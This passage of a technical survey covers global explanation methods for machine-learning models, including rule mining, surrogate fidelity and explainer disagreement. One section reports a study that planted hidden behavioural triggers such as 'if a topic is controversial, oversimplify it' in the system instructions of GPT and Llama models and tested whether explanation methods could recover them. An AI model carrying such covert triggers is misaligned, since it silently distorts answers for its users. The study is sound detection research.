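Smaller rule sets sometimes had higher fidelity. For the same forest, a looser filter at the last step left 27 rules with a fidelity of 0.829, while a stricter one left 6 with 0.874. Setzu and colleagues suspect that some poor rules get through because they happen to do well on a single batch.

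### CEGA and characteristic rules

CEGA, introduced in *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* (Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2024), accepts any local explainer and turns each explanation into a set of items. If the explainer returns a rule, the items are the rule's conditions and the predicted class. If it returns feature scores, CEGA keeps the features whose scores exceed a small threshold and pairs each with the class it supports. Before creating the items, CEGA divides the range of each numerical feature into five equal intervals.

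A standard data-mining algorithm, Apriori, then looks for items that often occur together. It starts with single items and extends only the frequent ones, since a set can't be frequent unless all of its subsets are. CEGA can write the result in two directions. A discriminative rule goes from conditions to class, and a characteristic rule goes from class to conditions. The confidence of each is a conditional probability:

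$$\text{discriminative: } P(\text{class} \mid \text{conditions}) \qquad \text{characteristic: } P(\text{conditions} \mid \text{class})$$

For the German credit data, the characteristic rules based on SHAP include "good: purpose is a used car", with a confidence of 0.993. This figure measures how consistently SHAP linked used cars with the good class, not the share of good borrowers who were buying them, because CEGA counts explanations rather than borrowers. When a borrower isn't buying a used car and this counts towards "bad", CEGA adds "used car" to that borrower's items for "good".

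One filtering step in CEGA removes a rule if another rule for the same class has a subset of its conditions and a higher confidence. Adding a condition to a characteristic rule can never raise its confidence, because it can't increase the number of cases that meet all the conditions. A longer characteristic rule can therefore survive only if its confidence equals that of the shorter ones, so the filter usually removes the combinations of features that the mining found. All eleven characteristic rules that Alkhatib and colleagues print for German credit have a single condition.

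Alkhatib and colleagues compared how well CEGA, Anchors and GLocalX explain XGBoost tree ensembles on 20 datasets. Anchors supplied the local rules for all three. CEGA and Anchors did not differ significantly in fidelity, but Anchors often needed hundreds of rules, while CEGA needed between 3 and 20. On the Adult census data, Anchors had 378 rules and a ROC-AUC of 0.93, measured against the model's predictions. GLocalX had 23 rules and a ROC-AUC of 0.87, and CEGA had 7 rules and a ROC-AUC of 0.91.

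GLocalX had significantly lower fidelity than both, though some of its results look like failures of the set-up. On a dataset of social mobility, its three rules covered 4 per cent of the cases, and its predictions matched the model's on 18 per cent. With an AUC of 0.5, it was in effect predicting the same class every time. Always predicting the other class would have matched about 82 per cent. On the mc1 dataset, GLocalX matched 97 per cent of predictions with two rules that covered 3 per cent of the cases, presumably because one class was so common that the default prediction nearly always matched the model's.

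CEGA's scores also need careful interpretation. Alkhatib and colleagues used naive Bayes to turn the rules into predictions. This classifier combines the evidence from all the rules as if they were independent. A person who reads seven one-condition rules doesn't do this calculation, so CEGA's fidelity scores measure the rules and the classifier together. In a second experiment, with SHAP as the explainer, the characteristic format had significantly higher fidelity than the discriminative format and far fewer rules. On Adult, for instance, the characteristic format had 7 rules and an AUC of 0.90, while the discriminative format had 177 rules and an AUC of 0.79.

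Rules from SHAP or Anchors generally had higher fidelity than rules from LIME, but there were exceptions. On a dataset of chess positions, the AUC was 0.96 with LIME and 0.68 with SHAP.

### CFIRE in five steps

CFIRE, which Müller and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the combinations of features together and fits the numerical conditions afterwards. It has five steps:

1. Apply a threshold to the scores of each local explanation, so that each feature is either important or not.
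2. Collect the resulting sets of important features for the cases that the model assigns to a class.
3. Find the closed frequent sets, meaning the combinations that occur often and that can't grow without losing some of the cases.
4. For each closed set, use only its features to fit a box or a small decision tree to the data. A box is one interval per feature, and each branch of a tree is also a conjunction of such conditions, so both produce terms.
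5. Choose among these terms greedily until they cover the class.

The third step is easiest to follow in an example from the paper. Six cases have the important features bce, abde, abde, abce, abcde and bcd, where each letter is a feature. With a threshold of one half, a set is frequent if it occurs in at least three cases. Nineteen sets pass:

| Cases | Frequent sets that occur in the same cases | Closed set |
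|---|---|---|
| 6 | b | b |
| 5 | e, be | be |
| 4 | a, ab, ae, abe | abe |
| 4 | c, bc | bc |
| 4 | d, bd | bd |
| 3 | ce, bce | bce |
| 3 | ad, de, abd, ade, bde, abde | abde |

In every case where a is important, b and e are too, so the sets a, ab, ae and abe describe the same four cases. Keeping only the largest, abe, loses no information about which features occur together. Doing this for all 19 frequent sets leaves 7 closed ones. Fitting a term for each of the 19 would repeat work on the same cases, and a term built from a alone would have fewer features to separate the class from the others.

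Suppose that only the terms from abe, bc and bd exclude cases of other classes, and that each covers exactly the cases in which its features were important. Each term then covers four of the six cases. If the greedy choice starts with the term from abe, the first and last cases remain uncovered. The term from bc covers both, while the term from bd covers only the last, so the final rule has two terms, one with intervals for a, b and e, and one with intervals for b and c.

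Both thresholds can hide combinations of features. If the frequency threshold is one half, a combination that decides 10 per cent of the cases in a class never becomes a term, however large its scores. In the earlier loan example, this step would drop bankruptcy unless the two applicants it affected were a large part of the rejections. A lower threshold would keep it, but would also produce more closed sets and more terms to fit. The score threshold matters most for explainers that give every feature a nonzero score. If it is too low, every feature counts as important in every case, and the only closed set is the full list.

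### Why the smallest rule set is hard to find

The ideal rule set is the shortest one that covers every case of the class and no others. Finding it is NP-hard, and a timetable problem shows why.

Suppose a university wants to hold its exams in as few time slots as possible, and two exams clash if any student takes both. We can represent this with one feature per exam. For each exam, there is a case inside the class that has 0 for that exam and 1 for all the others. For each pair of clashing exams, there is a case outside the class that has 0 for both and 1 for the rest.

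No error-free term can cover the cases of two clashing exams. A term that covers both cases can't require any zeros, and it can require ones only for the other exams. The outside case for that pair has all those ones too, so the term would wrongly cover it. Exams whose cases share an error-free term therefore never clash and can share a slot. Conversely, each slot gives a valid term, "1 for every exam that is not in this slot".

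The smallest error-free rule set thus has exactly as many terms as the shortest timetable has slots, so a fast method for finding the smallest rule set would also find the shortest timetable. Finding the shortest timetable is graph colouring, a standard NP-hard problem.

CFIRE avoids part of this difficulty by preparing a limited list of terms in advance. Choosing the fewest terms from the list is still NP-hard, because it is the set cover problem. But if the list can cover all $n$ cases, the greedy method needs at most $1 + \ln n$ times as many terms as the smallest selection that covers them. For 1,000 cases, that is about 8 times as many at worst. This bound only compares selections from the list, so it doesn't account for better terms that were left off.

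### CFIRE and Anchors on 700 networks

Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 14 datasets and trained 50 neural networks on each. Networks with the same accuracy can rely on different features (the Rashomon effect), so CFIRE could produce good rules for a single network by luck.

| Method | Networks with inadequate rules | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| CFIRE | 13 | 2% |
| Anchors, same number of terms as CFIRE | 564 | 81% |
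| Anchors, no limit | 65 | 9% |

Anchors does badly at equal size because each anchor explains one case, and a handful of them leaves much of the data uncovered. Without the size limit, Anchors used 2.2 times as many terms as CFIRE and still failed on more networks, but it scored higher than CFIRE on 8 of the 14 tasks. CFIRE is the better choice for someone who needs a short rule set that rarely fails. A user who can accept about twice as many terms would often get a closer match from Anchors.

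CFIRE also ran faster in their tests. These methods spend much of their runtime on the local explanations, and Anchors has to run the model many more times per case than a gradient explainer does. GLocalX takes additional time because it compares rule sets in pairs. The 6,837 local rules that Setzu and colleagues used for Adult make more than 23 million pairs at the start, which helps explain the long runtimes that Seppäläinen and colleagues measured.

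### Explaining the model or imitating it

All of these methods produce rules that predict the model's output, but such rules can also be learned without local explanations. One can label a dataset with the model's predictions and train a decision tree on those labels as a surrogate for the model. If the surrogate matches the model as well as these methods do, with equally few rules, then using local explanations needs some other justification.

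Setzu and colleagues ran this comparison, training three surrogates on the same cases they had explained locally: a full decision tree, a tree with at most four levels, and CPAR, an algorithm that learns rules directly. The table gives each method's fidelity on held-out data, with the number of rules in brackets.

| Data and model | GLocalX | Four-level tree | CPAR | Full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
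| Adult, neural network | 0.912 (5) | 0.908 (28) | **0.929** (100) | 0.917 (1,068) |
| Adult, random forest | 0.902 (10) | 0.935 (26) | 0.944 (107) | **0.959** (926) |
| Adult, support vector machine | 0.865 (10) | 0.854 (24) | 0.848 (95) | **0.875** (2,956) |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.759 (3) | 0.780 (30) | **0.821** (69) | 0.789 (1,014) |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.870 (6) | 0.886 (30) | **0.908** (53) | 0.906 (452) |
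| COMPAS, support vector machine | 0.860 (6) | 0.850 (30) | 0.858 (70) | **0.875** (824) |
| Tax fraud, random forest | **0.854** (26) | 0.836 (28) | 0.850 (221) | 0.853 (976) |
| German credit, random forest | 0.786 (2) | 0.796 (28) | 0.773 (18) | **0.830** (76) |

In seven of the eight rows, at least one direct surrogate has higher fidelity than GLocalX. The large surrogates are too long to read, so the four-level tree is the fairer comparison. Its fidelity is higher than GLocalX's in four rows and lower in four, mostly by small margins. On German credit, the difference is one person in a test set of 89. GLocalX uses fewer rules, in most rows between 2 and 10 against 24 to 30. But a three-level tree has at most eight rules, and the comparison does not include one. The evidence therefore shows that merging local rules can produce a compact imitation, but not that it has higher fidelity than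 a small tree.

GLocalX has a clearer advantage when the data are confidential. Setzu and colleagues gave it only the local rules and a rough estimate of the feature distribution. It generated artificial cases from that estimate, and its fidelity fell by about 0.03 at most. An auditor who receives explanations but can't see the data or query the model couldn't train a direct surrogate.

Fidelity has a more basic limit, which applies to every method in the table. Suppose a model approves a loan if and only if income is at least 30,000, and everyone in the data who meets this threshold has savings of at least 5,000, while nobody else does. The rule "approve if savings are at least 5,000" then has perfect fidelity, although the model never uses savings. A tree trained on the model's outputs could split on either feature and fit them equally well. The two rules differ only for people outside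 the pattern, such as a high earner without savings.

Local explanations can help here, because the explainer runs the model on inputs that the dataset doesn't contain. SHAP with marginal masking pairs high incomes with low savings. Savings make no difference to the model's output, so they get a score of zero, and CFIRE's rule would use income. With conditional masking, each feature gets half the credit, and the rule could contain either or both. The rules therefore depend on how the explainer measures importance, and they inherit errors like the one in the ring example, where SHAP gave zero to a feature that the model used.

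*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists comparing a surrogate's outputs with the model's as a common test. This doesn't check whether the surrogate uses the right feature, so both rules for the loan model would pass perfectly. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) mentions a stricter test called internal fidelity, which compares the surrogate's attribution scores with the model's. The savings rule would fail this test under marginal masking, because SHAP would attribute the rule's output to savings and the model's output to income. But the result depends on which explainer computes the scores.

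Rules that name the wrong feature can seriously mislead their readers. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) constructed misleading explanations and showed them to domain experts. They found that a high-fidelity explanation may fail to reflect a model's biases and can lead experts to trust a model they shouldn't. Similarly, the six COMPAS rules match the forest on 86 per cent of cases without mentioning race, but this doesn't establish whether the forest uses race or something correlated with it.

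The remaining disagreements are also a problem. Ribeiro and colleagues object to simple global imitations of complex models because users can't tell where the imitation holds. Reporting fidelity for each rule answers part of this objection. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), which presents a tool for asking questions about decision trees, describes the fidelity of a leaf as the estimated probability that the model agrees with the tree there, and treats high fidelity as a precondition for using a tree in place of the original model. Even when fidelity is high, the cases where the two differ may be the interesting ones. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found that linear surrogates could closely match a neural network's output in regression tasks and still predict the true outcomes less well than the network. In some cases they did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.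 The small part of the network's behavior that the surrogates missed included what made its predictions better.

### Recovering a rule that someone planted

A sharper test is to give a model a known rule and see whether a method finds it. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) did this with GPT and Llama models by writing 14 triggers into their system instructions, in the style of "if a topic is controversial, oversimplify it". Some triggers had one condition, some combined several, and some applied to separate ranges of a feature.

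Rules of this kind need tabular data, so Sovrano asked each model to rate topics on 11 properties, such as how controversial or common they are. He then measured properties of the model's explanations of those topics, including length, readability and sentiment. The task was to recover the trigger from the two sets of numbers.

One contestant was RuleFit, a surrogate that doesn't use attribution scores. It trains an ensemble of trees on the outputs, turns the branches into candidate rules, and uses the lasso to select a few. Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, adds SHAP to this process. It first computes a global impact score for each feature:

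$$I_j = \operatorname{mean}_i |W_{ij}| + \operatorname{std}_i |W_{ij}|$$

The trees then consider features with high scores more often, and the lasso favours rules that contain them. The standard deviation gives a higher rank to features that rarely matter but have a large effect when they do. In the earlier example of 100 loan applicants, it moves bankruptcy from last place to first, with a score of 0.96, ahead of postcode at 0.60, income at 0.50 and savings at 0.20.

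RuleSHAP ranked the planted trigger first in 57 per cent of the tests on average, compared with 31 per cent for RuleFit, and it returned 12 per cent fewer rules. Plain decision-tree surrogates didn't recover any trigger exactly. SHAP on its own ranked the features of combined triggers better than RuleFit did, but it couldn't express them as rules. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) also combines rule learning with feature importance for tabular models.

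This is better evidence for using attribution scores than any of the fidelity comparisons, because the correct rule was known in advance. But it covers only a method that uses the scores to guide a surrogate, not methods like GLocalX, CEGA and CFIRE that merge or mine local explanations. Even RuleSHAP failed to rank the correct rule first in more than four tests out of ten, and recovery became less accurate as the triggers became more complex. Sovrano notes that the planted triggers were simpler than many that occur in practice.

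## Global rules over words, graph patterns and concepts

Rule mining works on tables because a condition such as "income below 20,000" can be tested on every row. Texts and graphs have no shared columns, so a method first has to translate their local explanations into units that recur, such as words, pieces of a graph, or concepts like "violence". This translation can introduce errors before any rules exist.

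### Words and phrases

Words need the least translation into rule conditions. *From large language models to small logic programs* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024) presents GELPE, a method that reduces each word to its dictionary form, or lemma. GELPE averages a local explainer's scores for each lemma and keeps the highest-scoring lemmas for each class. It then records which of these lemmas each text contains and which pairs of them occur close together. If the lemmas are "animal", "face" and "leg", the sentence "The dog is an animal with four legs" contains "animal", "leg" and the pair "animal, leg", but not "face". A decision tree is trained to predict the model's output from these records, and its branches become an ordered list of rules, each of which applies only if no earlier rule did. For a BERT model that detects spam in YouTube comments, 32 rules based on LIME scores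 matched 88 per cent of the model's predictions. Words that indicated spam included "subscribe" and the misspelling "suscribe".

Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, get their rules from the training texts and the model's predictions, without using local explanations:

1. Find word sequences that occur often in the training texts.
2. Keep a sequence $s$ if it strongly co-occurs with one predicted class $y$. The measure is $\log\frac{P(y|s)}{P(y)}$ divided by $-\log P(s,y)$, which is 0 for unrelated pairs and 1 for pairs that always occur together.
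3. Put the sequence into other contexts and run the model again. Keep the rule if the average prediction for the class is above 0.7.

On film reviews, the second step reduced 350 frequent sequences to 228, and the third reduced them to 154. One rule for BERT is "because he's → negative", although "because he's" expresses no opinion.

The third step provides evidence of influence because it changes the input and measures the effect on the output. But Zhang and colleagues use only contexts on which the model is nearly undecided, where a small effect is enough to change the prediction. A phrase that passes may not outweigh strong words in an actual review. Like masking, the test also often uses unrealistic inputs, because many of the new texts are ungrammatical, such as "general beauty of this part 't seem to breathtaking".

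Zhang and colleagues also planted phrases such as "ten nine eight seven" in the training texts, mostly in texts with the same label. When the phrases were frequent and strongly tied to one label, DISCO recovered them on three of the four datasets.

Local explanations come in only afterwards, as a check on the finished rules. The agreement score measures whether a rule's words rank highest in the local explanation of a text that the rule covers. It is based on nDCG, a measure of search results that gives more credit to hits near the top. Suppose an explainer scores the text "a b c" as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so the ranking is b, c, a, and the rule consists of a and b. Only b is in the top two places. The score compares this with the best possible order, b followed by a:

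$$\frac{0.5/\log_2 2}{0.5/\log_2 2 + 0.1/\log_2 3} = 0.89$$

This score is high for a rule in which one of the two words ranks last. Each word is weighted by its attribution score, so a word with a low attribution score hardly lowers the result. With equal weights, the rule would score 0.61.

For the 15 rules with the widest coverage, the average agreement with LIME was 0.91 on film reviews, 0.84 on single sentences from reviews and 0.90 on a reading-comprehension dataset. With ExPred, an explainer trained on evidence marked by people, the averages were 0.70, 0.82 and 0.81. Rules that had passed only the first two steps scored about the same, so the agreement score is a poor test of whether a phrase causes the prediction.

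### Graph patterns

A graph neural network makes predictions about nodes and the edges between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A local explanation is usually a piece of the graph, and two pieces rarely match exactly. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, therefore group similar pieces before looking for rules. Their method, GLGExplainer, works as follows:

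1. A local explainer, PGExplainer, scores the edges of each graph. Dropping the low-scoring edges leaves one or more connected pieces.
2. A second graph neural network turns each piece into a vector $e$ of ten numbers.
3. The method compares $e$ with a few learned vectors, the prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$, and assigns the piece to the closest one.
4. A small network predicts the original model's output from the list of prototypes present in the graph. Each combination of prototypes that leads to a class becomes a term, and "or" joins the terms into a formula.

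The strength of the match to prototype $i$ is its share of the total closeness:

$$\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\|e-p_i\|^2+1}{\|e-p_i\|^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Steps 2 to 4 learn together. The training objective rewards matching the model's predictions, and also keeps every prototype close to some piece and every piece close to some prototype.

Azzolin and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. Fidelity here refers to the small network, not the formula. Purity is the share of pieces in a group that have the group's most common label, averaged over the groups.

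| Data | Task | Fidelity | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial graphs | Does the graph contain exactly two of three shapes (house, grid, wheel)? | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 4,337 molecules | Does the molecule cause mutations? | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 1,760 hospital contact networks | Is the person at the centre a doctor or a nurse? | 0.85 | 0.78 |

For the molecules, the raw formula was "NO₂, or NO₂ and something else", which simplifies to "if the molecule contains an NO₂ group, the model predicts that it causes mutations". Chemists already associate this group with mutations. But the researchers had set the cut-off for edge scores on this dataset to the value that best reproduced the known chemical patterns, which made the method more likely to find this rule.

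The formula for the artificial graphs is more impressive because it exposed a mistake in the original model. Graphs with all three shapes belong to the same class as graphs with none or one, but the formula placed them with the two-shape graphs. The original model made the same mistake on every training graph with all three shapes. A method that learned only the correct labels would have missed this.

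Fidelity can be high even when the groups make little sense. On validation data for the artificial graphs, fidelity was 0.93 with two prototypes and 0.95 with six, while purity rose from 0.42 to 0.84. The training rewards any grouping that helps to predict the class, even if its members have little in common. For example, one of the six groups collected pieces that contained at least two shapes. Such pieces occurred only in the two-shape class, so this group alone was enough to predict that class. The formula was supposed to show how the model combines shapes, but this group already contained combinations. Azzolin and colleagues had to rewrite the group as a combination of shapes to make the formula readable.

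### Concepts named by a language model

Concepts can capture what many differently worded texts have in common, but something has to name them. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, leave this to language models. They explain Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, two language models that act as judges and label prompts as harmful or harmless. Their local method, CLoVE, has three steps:

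1. A separate language model gives reasons for each possible verdict and condenses them into concepts.
2. LIME finds the words that pushed the judge towards each verdict.
3. A verifier, also a language model, discards any concept that these words do not support.

One judge wrongly labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. LIME identified "cut off" as evidence for that label, and "fish" and "cooking" as evidence against it. The explanation was that the question is harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite its "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". It is hard to see how "fish" and "cooking" support "genuine inquiry", but the verifier accepted it.

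The global method, GloVE, makes each concept a node in a graph and draws arrows from each explanation's "because" concepts to its "despite" concepts. It then selects similar concepts that support the same verdict and has a language model propose common labels for them. FactReasoner, a tool that estimates how likely one statement is to follow from another, identifies the label that follows from the most concepts. GloVE merges those concepts into one node, which keeps all their arrows, and repeats these steps. Each remaining "because" concept gives one rule.

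Another of the paper's examples is a question about building a weapon in Minecraft, which the judge labels harmful because it requests a weapon, despite the video game context. Suppose GloVE merges the "because" concepts of both examples under the label "violence". Leaving out "genuine inquiry", the global rule would be:

> Harmful if violence, despite culinary context or video game context.

This rule also covers a request for a weapon in a culinary context, a combination that neither explanation contained. Gajcin and colleagues prove that merging preserves every link between concepts, but it can also create new ones. By their definition, a rule with "despite" concepts applies only if at least one of those concepts is present. This rule would therefore not match a violent prompt with no innocent context, which is the clearest case.

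The label can also introduce error. FactReasoner checks that "cutting off heads" implies "violence", but it doesn't check that other kinds of violence affect the judge in the same way. Choosing the label that follows from the most concepts favours broad labels, since almost any concept implies a sufficiently vague label.

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE on seven datasets. The table shows the fidelity of each rule set:

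| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | **0.88** | 0.61 | 0.93 | **0.97** |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | **0.98** | 0.34 | 0.97 | **0.99** |
| OpenAI moderation | **0.83** | 0.71 | 0.57 | **0.68** |
| SafeRLHF | **0.84** | 0.56 | **0.70** | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | **0.95** | 0.22 | 0.97 | **0.99** |
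| XSTest | **0.74** | 0.52 | 0.60 | **0.63** |

GloVE is clearly better for Granite Guardian, but GELPE is ahead on five of the seven datasets for Llama Guard. The figures for SimpleSafetyTests are among the highest but mean little, because the dataset contains only harmful prompts and a single rule that labels everything harmful would match a good judge almost perfectly. GELPE's lead on XSTest is also misleading. Its F1 score there was only 0.08, against 0.66 for GloVE, which suggests its rules hardly ever identified the prompts that Llama Guard labeled harmful. Small differences are unreliable too, since GloVE's fidelity to Granite Guardian on the OpenAI data was 0.83 in this comparison and 0.74 in another experiment in the same paper.

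The other experiment removed FactReasoner. For Granite Guardian, fidelity fell from 0.88 to 0.05 on AgentHarm and from 0.99 to 0 on SimpleSafetyTests, so the rules contradicted nearly every verdict. But fidelity rose from 0.93 to 1 on HarmBench, and for Llama Guard it rose on two datasets. Checking the labels seems to prevent the worst failures without reliably improving the rules.

The rules did little to help people predict the judge's verdicts. Eighteen employees at the researchers' organisation each tried to do so for ten XSTest prompts. Those who had seen GloVE's rules were right 60 per cent of the time and those who had seen GELPE's were right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the explanations.

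They also describe CLoVE's concepts as sufficient to flip the verdict, but none of its steps removes a concept from a prompt and runs the judge again. The verifier only compares the concept with a list of words. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gives a reason to distrust this kind of check. Three language models rated explanations of why a request had been denied. The best model could tell almost perfectly whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request allowed, with a ROC-AUC of 0.97. The models were much worse at judging whether an explanation's reasons were correct. Each gave 84 to 89 per cent of explanations a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, and none had a ROC-AUC above 0.62. The task differs from CLoVE's, but asking whether a concept fits is closer to asking whether the reasons are correct, which the models judged poorly.

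Other methods use the language model for a narrower task. *GIFT* generates altered images that show what affects an image classifier's decision, then uses a vision-language model to describe the changes in words. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* uses a language model to find concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected answers, but uses a regression to determine how much each concept matters.

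### Sets of features that preserve predictions on average

One can also define a global explanation directly, without collecting local ones. The strictest definition requires a set of features whose values always determine the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that the features shared by any two such sets also form such a set, so there is only one smallest set. It contains every feature that can change the prediction, which in practice may be all of them.

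A more useful definition tolerates some exceptions. Draw a random input $x$, then a second input $z$ that agrees with it on a set of features $K$. The relevance of $K$ is the probability that both get the same prediction:

$$\text{relevance}(K) = P_{x\sim D,\; z\sim D(\cdot|z_K=x_K)}\big(f(x)=f(z)\big)$$

For a fixed $x$, this is the precision of an anchor that fixes the features in $K$. The global version averages it over all inputs.

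Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a high income and low debt, and each condition independently holds for half of the applicants. The table compares the global relevance with the local relevance for a rejected applicant who has a high income and high debt:

| Features in $K$ | All applicants | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Income | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Income and debt | 1 | 1 |

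Adding income lowers the local relevance, because a high income makes rejection less likely. The global relevance never falls when $K$ grows. If the two predictions are coded as 1 and −1, and $f_K(x)$ is the average prediction for inputs that agree with $x$ on $K$, then

$$\text{relevance}(K) = \tfrac12\big(1 + \mathbb{E}[f_K(x)^2]\big)$$

Adding a feature splits the inputs into smaller groups, which can only raise the mean of the squared averages.

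This difference affects how hard it is to find a small set. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, studied a greedy algorithm that adds the most helpful feature at each step until the relevance reaches a chosen threshold. They proved that for neural networks and tree ensembles, with a fixed dataset and independent features, the resulting set is at most a constant factor larger than the smallest global set. For a single prediction, no fast algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains only one case. The global constant depends on the size of the dataset and on how the features interact, so it may not be small.

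Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, report this result but object that a dataset with many features covers only a tiny part of the input space. Their method considers every combination of feature values and looks for the best set of at most $k$ features. It breaks the classifier into components, each involving particular features, estimates the large components by running the model, and selects the features that account for the most. With high probability, the relevance of the selected set is within a chosen margin of the best possible.

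The method can find interactions that a greedy search misses. In one artificial test, one feature was useful alone and several others were useful only together. The greedy search usually chose the one feature and stopped, with an error of 0.25, while the new method found the full set in all 40 runs. On neural networks trained on nine real datasets, the new method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the greedy search. However, the greedy search was never more than 0.018 worse than the best set in these runs, and it took less than a second. The new method took 4 to 41 minutes for sets of five features on the datasets reported in detail.

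For a model trained on COMPAS, the best set of three tests was whether a person is over 31, whether they are under 25, and whether they have more than two prior offences. Two people with the same three answers get the same prediction about 86 per cent of the time. Unlike a rule, the set doesn't specify which answers lead to which prediction. The calculation treats the features as independent, so it includes people who are both over 31 and under 25. Koriche and Bounia leave extending it to dependent features as an open problem.

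## How much explainers disagree and what practitioners do about it

Most of the global scores and rule sets described so far start from a single explainer. A second explainer may give different scores for the same predictions, and so a different ranking or different rules. Readers of published work can rarely tell whether a second explainer would change the result. For *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) had a language model review 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics, and found that 86 per cent used only one explanation method.

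### What data scientists call a disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies in technology and finance for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; journal version 2024). Twenty-two almost always applied several explainers to the same prediction, and 21 (84 per cent) had often found that the results conflicted. The researchers recruited them through the companies' explainable machine learning groups, so the figures describe specialists rather than data scientists in general.

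The interviewees described four kinds of disagreement. Twenty-one said that two explanations disagree if their top features, usually the first five or ten, are different. Nineteen mentioned features with opposite signs. For example, one interviewee described two explanations of the same loan denial, where a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other. Eighteen mentioned a different order among the top features, and 16 looked at the order of particular features, such as whether salary matters more than credit score in a loan decision.

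All but one of the 25 practitioners said that scores from different explainers are not comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP values have to add up to the prediction. Krishna and colleagues therefore used only ranks and signs in their measures.

### Six measures applied to one loan applicant

Suppose two explainers score the same loan prediction as follows:

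| | Salary | Debt | Age | Job tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer 1 | +0.40 | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Explainer 2 | +2 | −3 | +0.5 | −1 |

Explainer 1 ranks the features by absolute score as salary, debt, age, tenure, and explainer 2 ranks them as debt, salary, tenure, age. Four of the measures compare the top $k$ features of each explanation, with $k = 3$ here. The other two compare the order of any set of features that the user chooses, here all four features.

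| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ that appears in both lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appears in both lists at the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appears in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appears in both lists with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order in both explanations | 4/6 |
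| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient for the two rankings | 0.6 |

The two top-three lists share salary and debt, with matching signs but in reversed order. Of the six possible pairs, only salary–debt and age–tenure change order. For the rank correlation, let $d_j$ be the difference between feature $j$'s two ranks and $n$ the number of features. Every feature moves by one place, so

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{4 \times 15} = 0.6$$

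The same two explanations therefore score anywhere from 0 to 0.67, so a published claim about how much explainers agree means little without the measure and the value of $k$.

Sign agreement is easy to misread. Tenure has opposite signs in the two explanations, which the interviewees would have called a clear conflict, but it doesn't count because it is outside the first explainer's top three features. With $k = 4$ it does count, and sign agreement becomes 3/4. Sign agreement can also be low when no signs conflict, because the lists share few features. It has to be read alongside feature agreement, which is its upper limit.

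Rank agreement is very strict. Take a text of 44 words and move the word in last place to first place. Every other word drops by one, so rank agreement is 0, although the two top-11 lists still share ten words and the rank correlation is 0.87. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version, weighted rank agreement, which gives partial credit to features at nearby ranks:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \text{ in both lists}}\left(1 - \frac{|d_j|}{k}\right)$$

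For the loan applicant, it is $\tfrac13\left(\tfrac23 + \tfrac23\right) = 0.44$ instead of 0. They found somewhat less disagreement with softer measures like this one.

### How well random rankings would do

One dataset in the study was COMPAS, which holds records of criminal defendants and here had seven features. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features. Two lists of five chosen from seven features must share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 60 per cent. Two random rankings share $5 \times 5/7 \approx 3.6$ top-five features on average, which is 71 per cent agreement.

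Krishna and colleagues count a feature agreement below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement. But for a single prediction the only possible values are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and random rankings reach 0.8 or more in 11 cases out of 21. A value of 0.8 is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The other measures have different chance levels. For seven features and $k = 5$, with the signs decided by coin flips, random explanations would score as follows:

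| Measure | Average for random explanations |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.71 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | 0.36 |
| Rank agreement | 0.14 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | 0 |

On COMPAS, the explainers scored higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures. Random explanations would produce the same pattern, so it isn't evidence that explainers agree on which features matter and disagree only on their order.

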